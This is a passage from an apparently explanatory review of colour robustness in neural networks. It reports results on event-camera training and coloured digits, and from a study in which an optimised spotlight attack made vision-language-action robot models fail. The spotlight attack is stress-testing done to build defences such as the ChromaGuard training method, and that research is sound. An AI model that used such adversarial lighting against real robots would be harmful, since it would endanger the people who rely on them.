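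Kihara and colleagues reduced this loss using an event camera, a sensor that records changes in brightness at each pixel but not colour. They trained a ResNet-34 on ordinary colour photographs, and also trained it to match the predictions of a network trained on event-camera recordings of the same pictures. Its accuracy barely changed when they rotated the hue, and it scored 64.6% on greyscale images, 2.2 points more than the standard network. But it scored 69.7% on ordinary colour images, 4.2 points less than the standard network. By the formula above, it would be more accurate overall only if more than about two-thirds of the images were grey.

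No training method can make greyscale input work when colour defines the class. Lengyel and colleagues showed this with red, green and blue handwritten digits that had to be classified by both digit and colour. A network that recognised every digit but picked the colour at random would be right a third of the time. The greyscale network scored 24.2%, an ordinary colour network 71.6%, and one with shared filters and no pooling 91.4%. Some combinations of digit and colour were rare in training, and sharing filters let the network apply what it had learned about a digit in one colour to the same digit in other colours.

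### Robots that learned to ignore colour

The loss of colour information can go unnoticed in a larger task if the usual tests can be passed without colour. *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, by Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka, gives an example with vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Most of the experiments used a small model called SmolVLA.

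The first tests took place in a simulator, where a spotlight with adjustable hue, saturation, brightness, height and beam angle shone on the robot's workspace. One condition used random settings. In the other, an optimisation program tried 300 settings to find those that most disrupted the robot's movements and made it fail.

The researchers compared the ordinary model with one trained on broad colour jitter. The jitter rotated the hue by up to 180 degrees in either direction, multiplied saturation by up to 4 and brightness by 0.2 to 3, and made smaller changes to contrast and sharpness. The table shows the share of tasks completed in the simulator. The last column is for greyscale images without the spotlight.

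| Task set | Training | Normal light | Random spotlight | Optimised spotlight | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | Ordinary | 81.2% | 15.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Spatial | Broad jitter | 79.4% | 77.4% | 78.8% | 80.1% |
| Object | Ordinary | 89.4% | 7.8% | 0.0% | 10.0% |
| Object | Broad jitter | 89.8% | 91.6% | 93.2% | 90.5% |
| Ten longer tasks | Ordinary | 58.4% | 22.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
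| Ten longer tasks | Broad jitter | 50.2% | 49.2% | 47.2% | 47.8% |

Random spotlights already caused most of the failures on the first two task sets, so the ordinary model was fragile even without an attacker. Training with broad jitter appeared to solve the problem almost completely, but the resulting model did about as well in greyscale as in colour, which suggests that it had stopped using colour. The robot rarely had to choose between objects of the same shape in the simulated tasks, so ignoring colour made little difference to its score.

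The researchers then tested a real robot arm on two tasks. In the first, it had to put a red ball in a bin. In the second, it had to pick either a red or a blue ball of the same shape, according to the instruction. They also trained a third model with the same jitter but without changing the hue, a method they call ChromaGuard. They ran 40 trials of each condition for the first task and 80 for the second.

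| Training | One ball, normal light | One ball, spotlight | Choosing by colour, normal light | Choosing by colour, spotlight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 67.5% | 0.0% | 78.8% | 21.3% |
| Broad jitter | 77.5% | 67.5% | 48.8% | 37.5% |
| Jitter with hue fixed | 85.0% | 67.5% | 95.0% | 88.8% |

In normal light, the model trained with broad jitter completed 39 of the 80 colour-choice trials and grasped the ball of the wrong colour in 37, so it was choosing almost at random. The ordinary model picked the wrong colour twice, and the model with fixed hue never did. The 95% confidence intervals extend about 10 points either side of most scores in this task, so the large differences are unlikely to be due to chance.

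Training a network to tolerate white-balance errors does not require hue changes as broad as these. Under the earlier blue cast, with factors of 0.63, 1 and 1.34, a red ball with RGB values of (0.7, 0.1, 0.1) becomes (0.44, 0.10, 0.13), which is darker but still clearly red. Rotating the original hue by 240 degrees turns the ball blue. If the label or instruction still says "red", training on such images teaches the network that the word is unrelated to the ball's colour.

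ChromaGuard was also the best method when the balls were red and pink, with success rates of 82.5% in normal light and 72.5% under the spotlight. On the red and blue balls, its success rate under the spotlight fell from 88.8% to 60.0% when the researchers kept brightness as well as hue fixed during training, and to 45.0% when they narrowed the ranges of brightness and saturation.

The results were much weaker with a second model, π0.5. With ChromaGuard, it completed only 51.3% of the colour-choice trials in normal light, and every failure involved the wrong ball. The ordinary version completed 47.5%, so the researchers suspect the problem came from the model's earlier training. Keeping hue fixed can preserve a model's ability to distinguish colours, but evidently only if the model has already learned to do so.

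The spotlight tests are also an imperfect guide to white-balance errors. A spotlight lights a scene unevenly and adds shadows and reflections. The real robot's cameras had automatic white balance and exposure switched on, so they may have removed some of the spotlight's tint or given the rest of the scene the opposite tint. ChromaGuard's training images contain no tinted greys, and brightness was important in the experiments, which suggests that much of the benefit came from learning to cope with glare and shadow. A model trained this way could still be vulnerable to a colour cast over the whole image.
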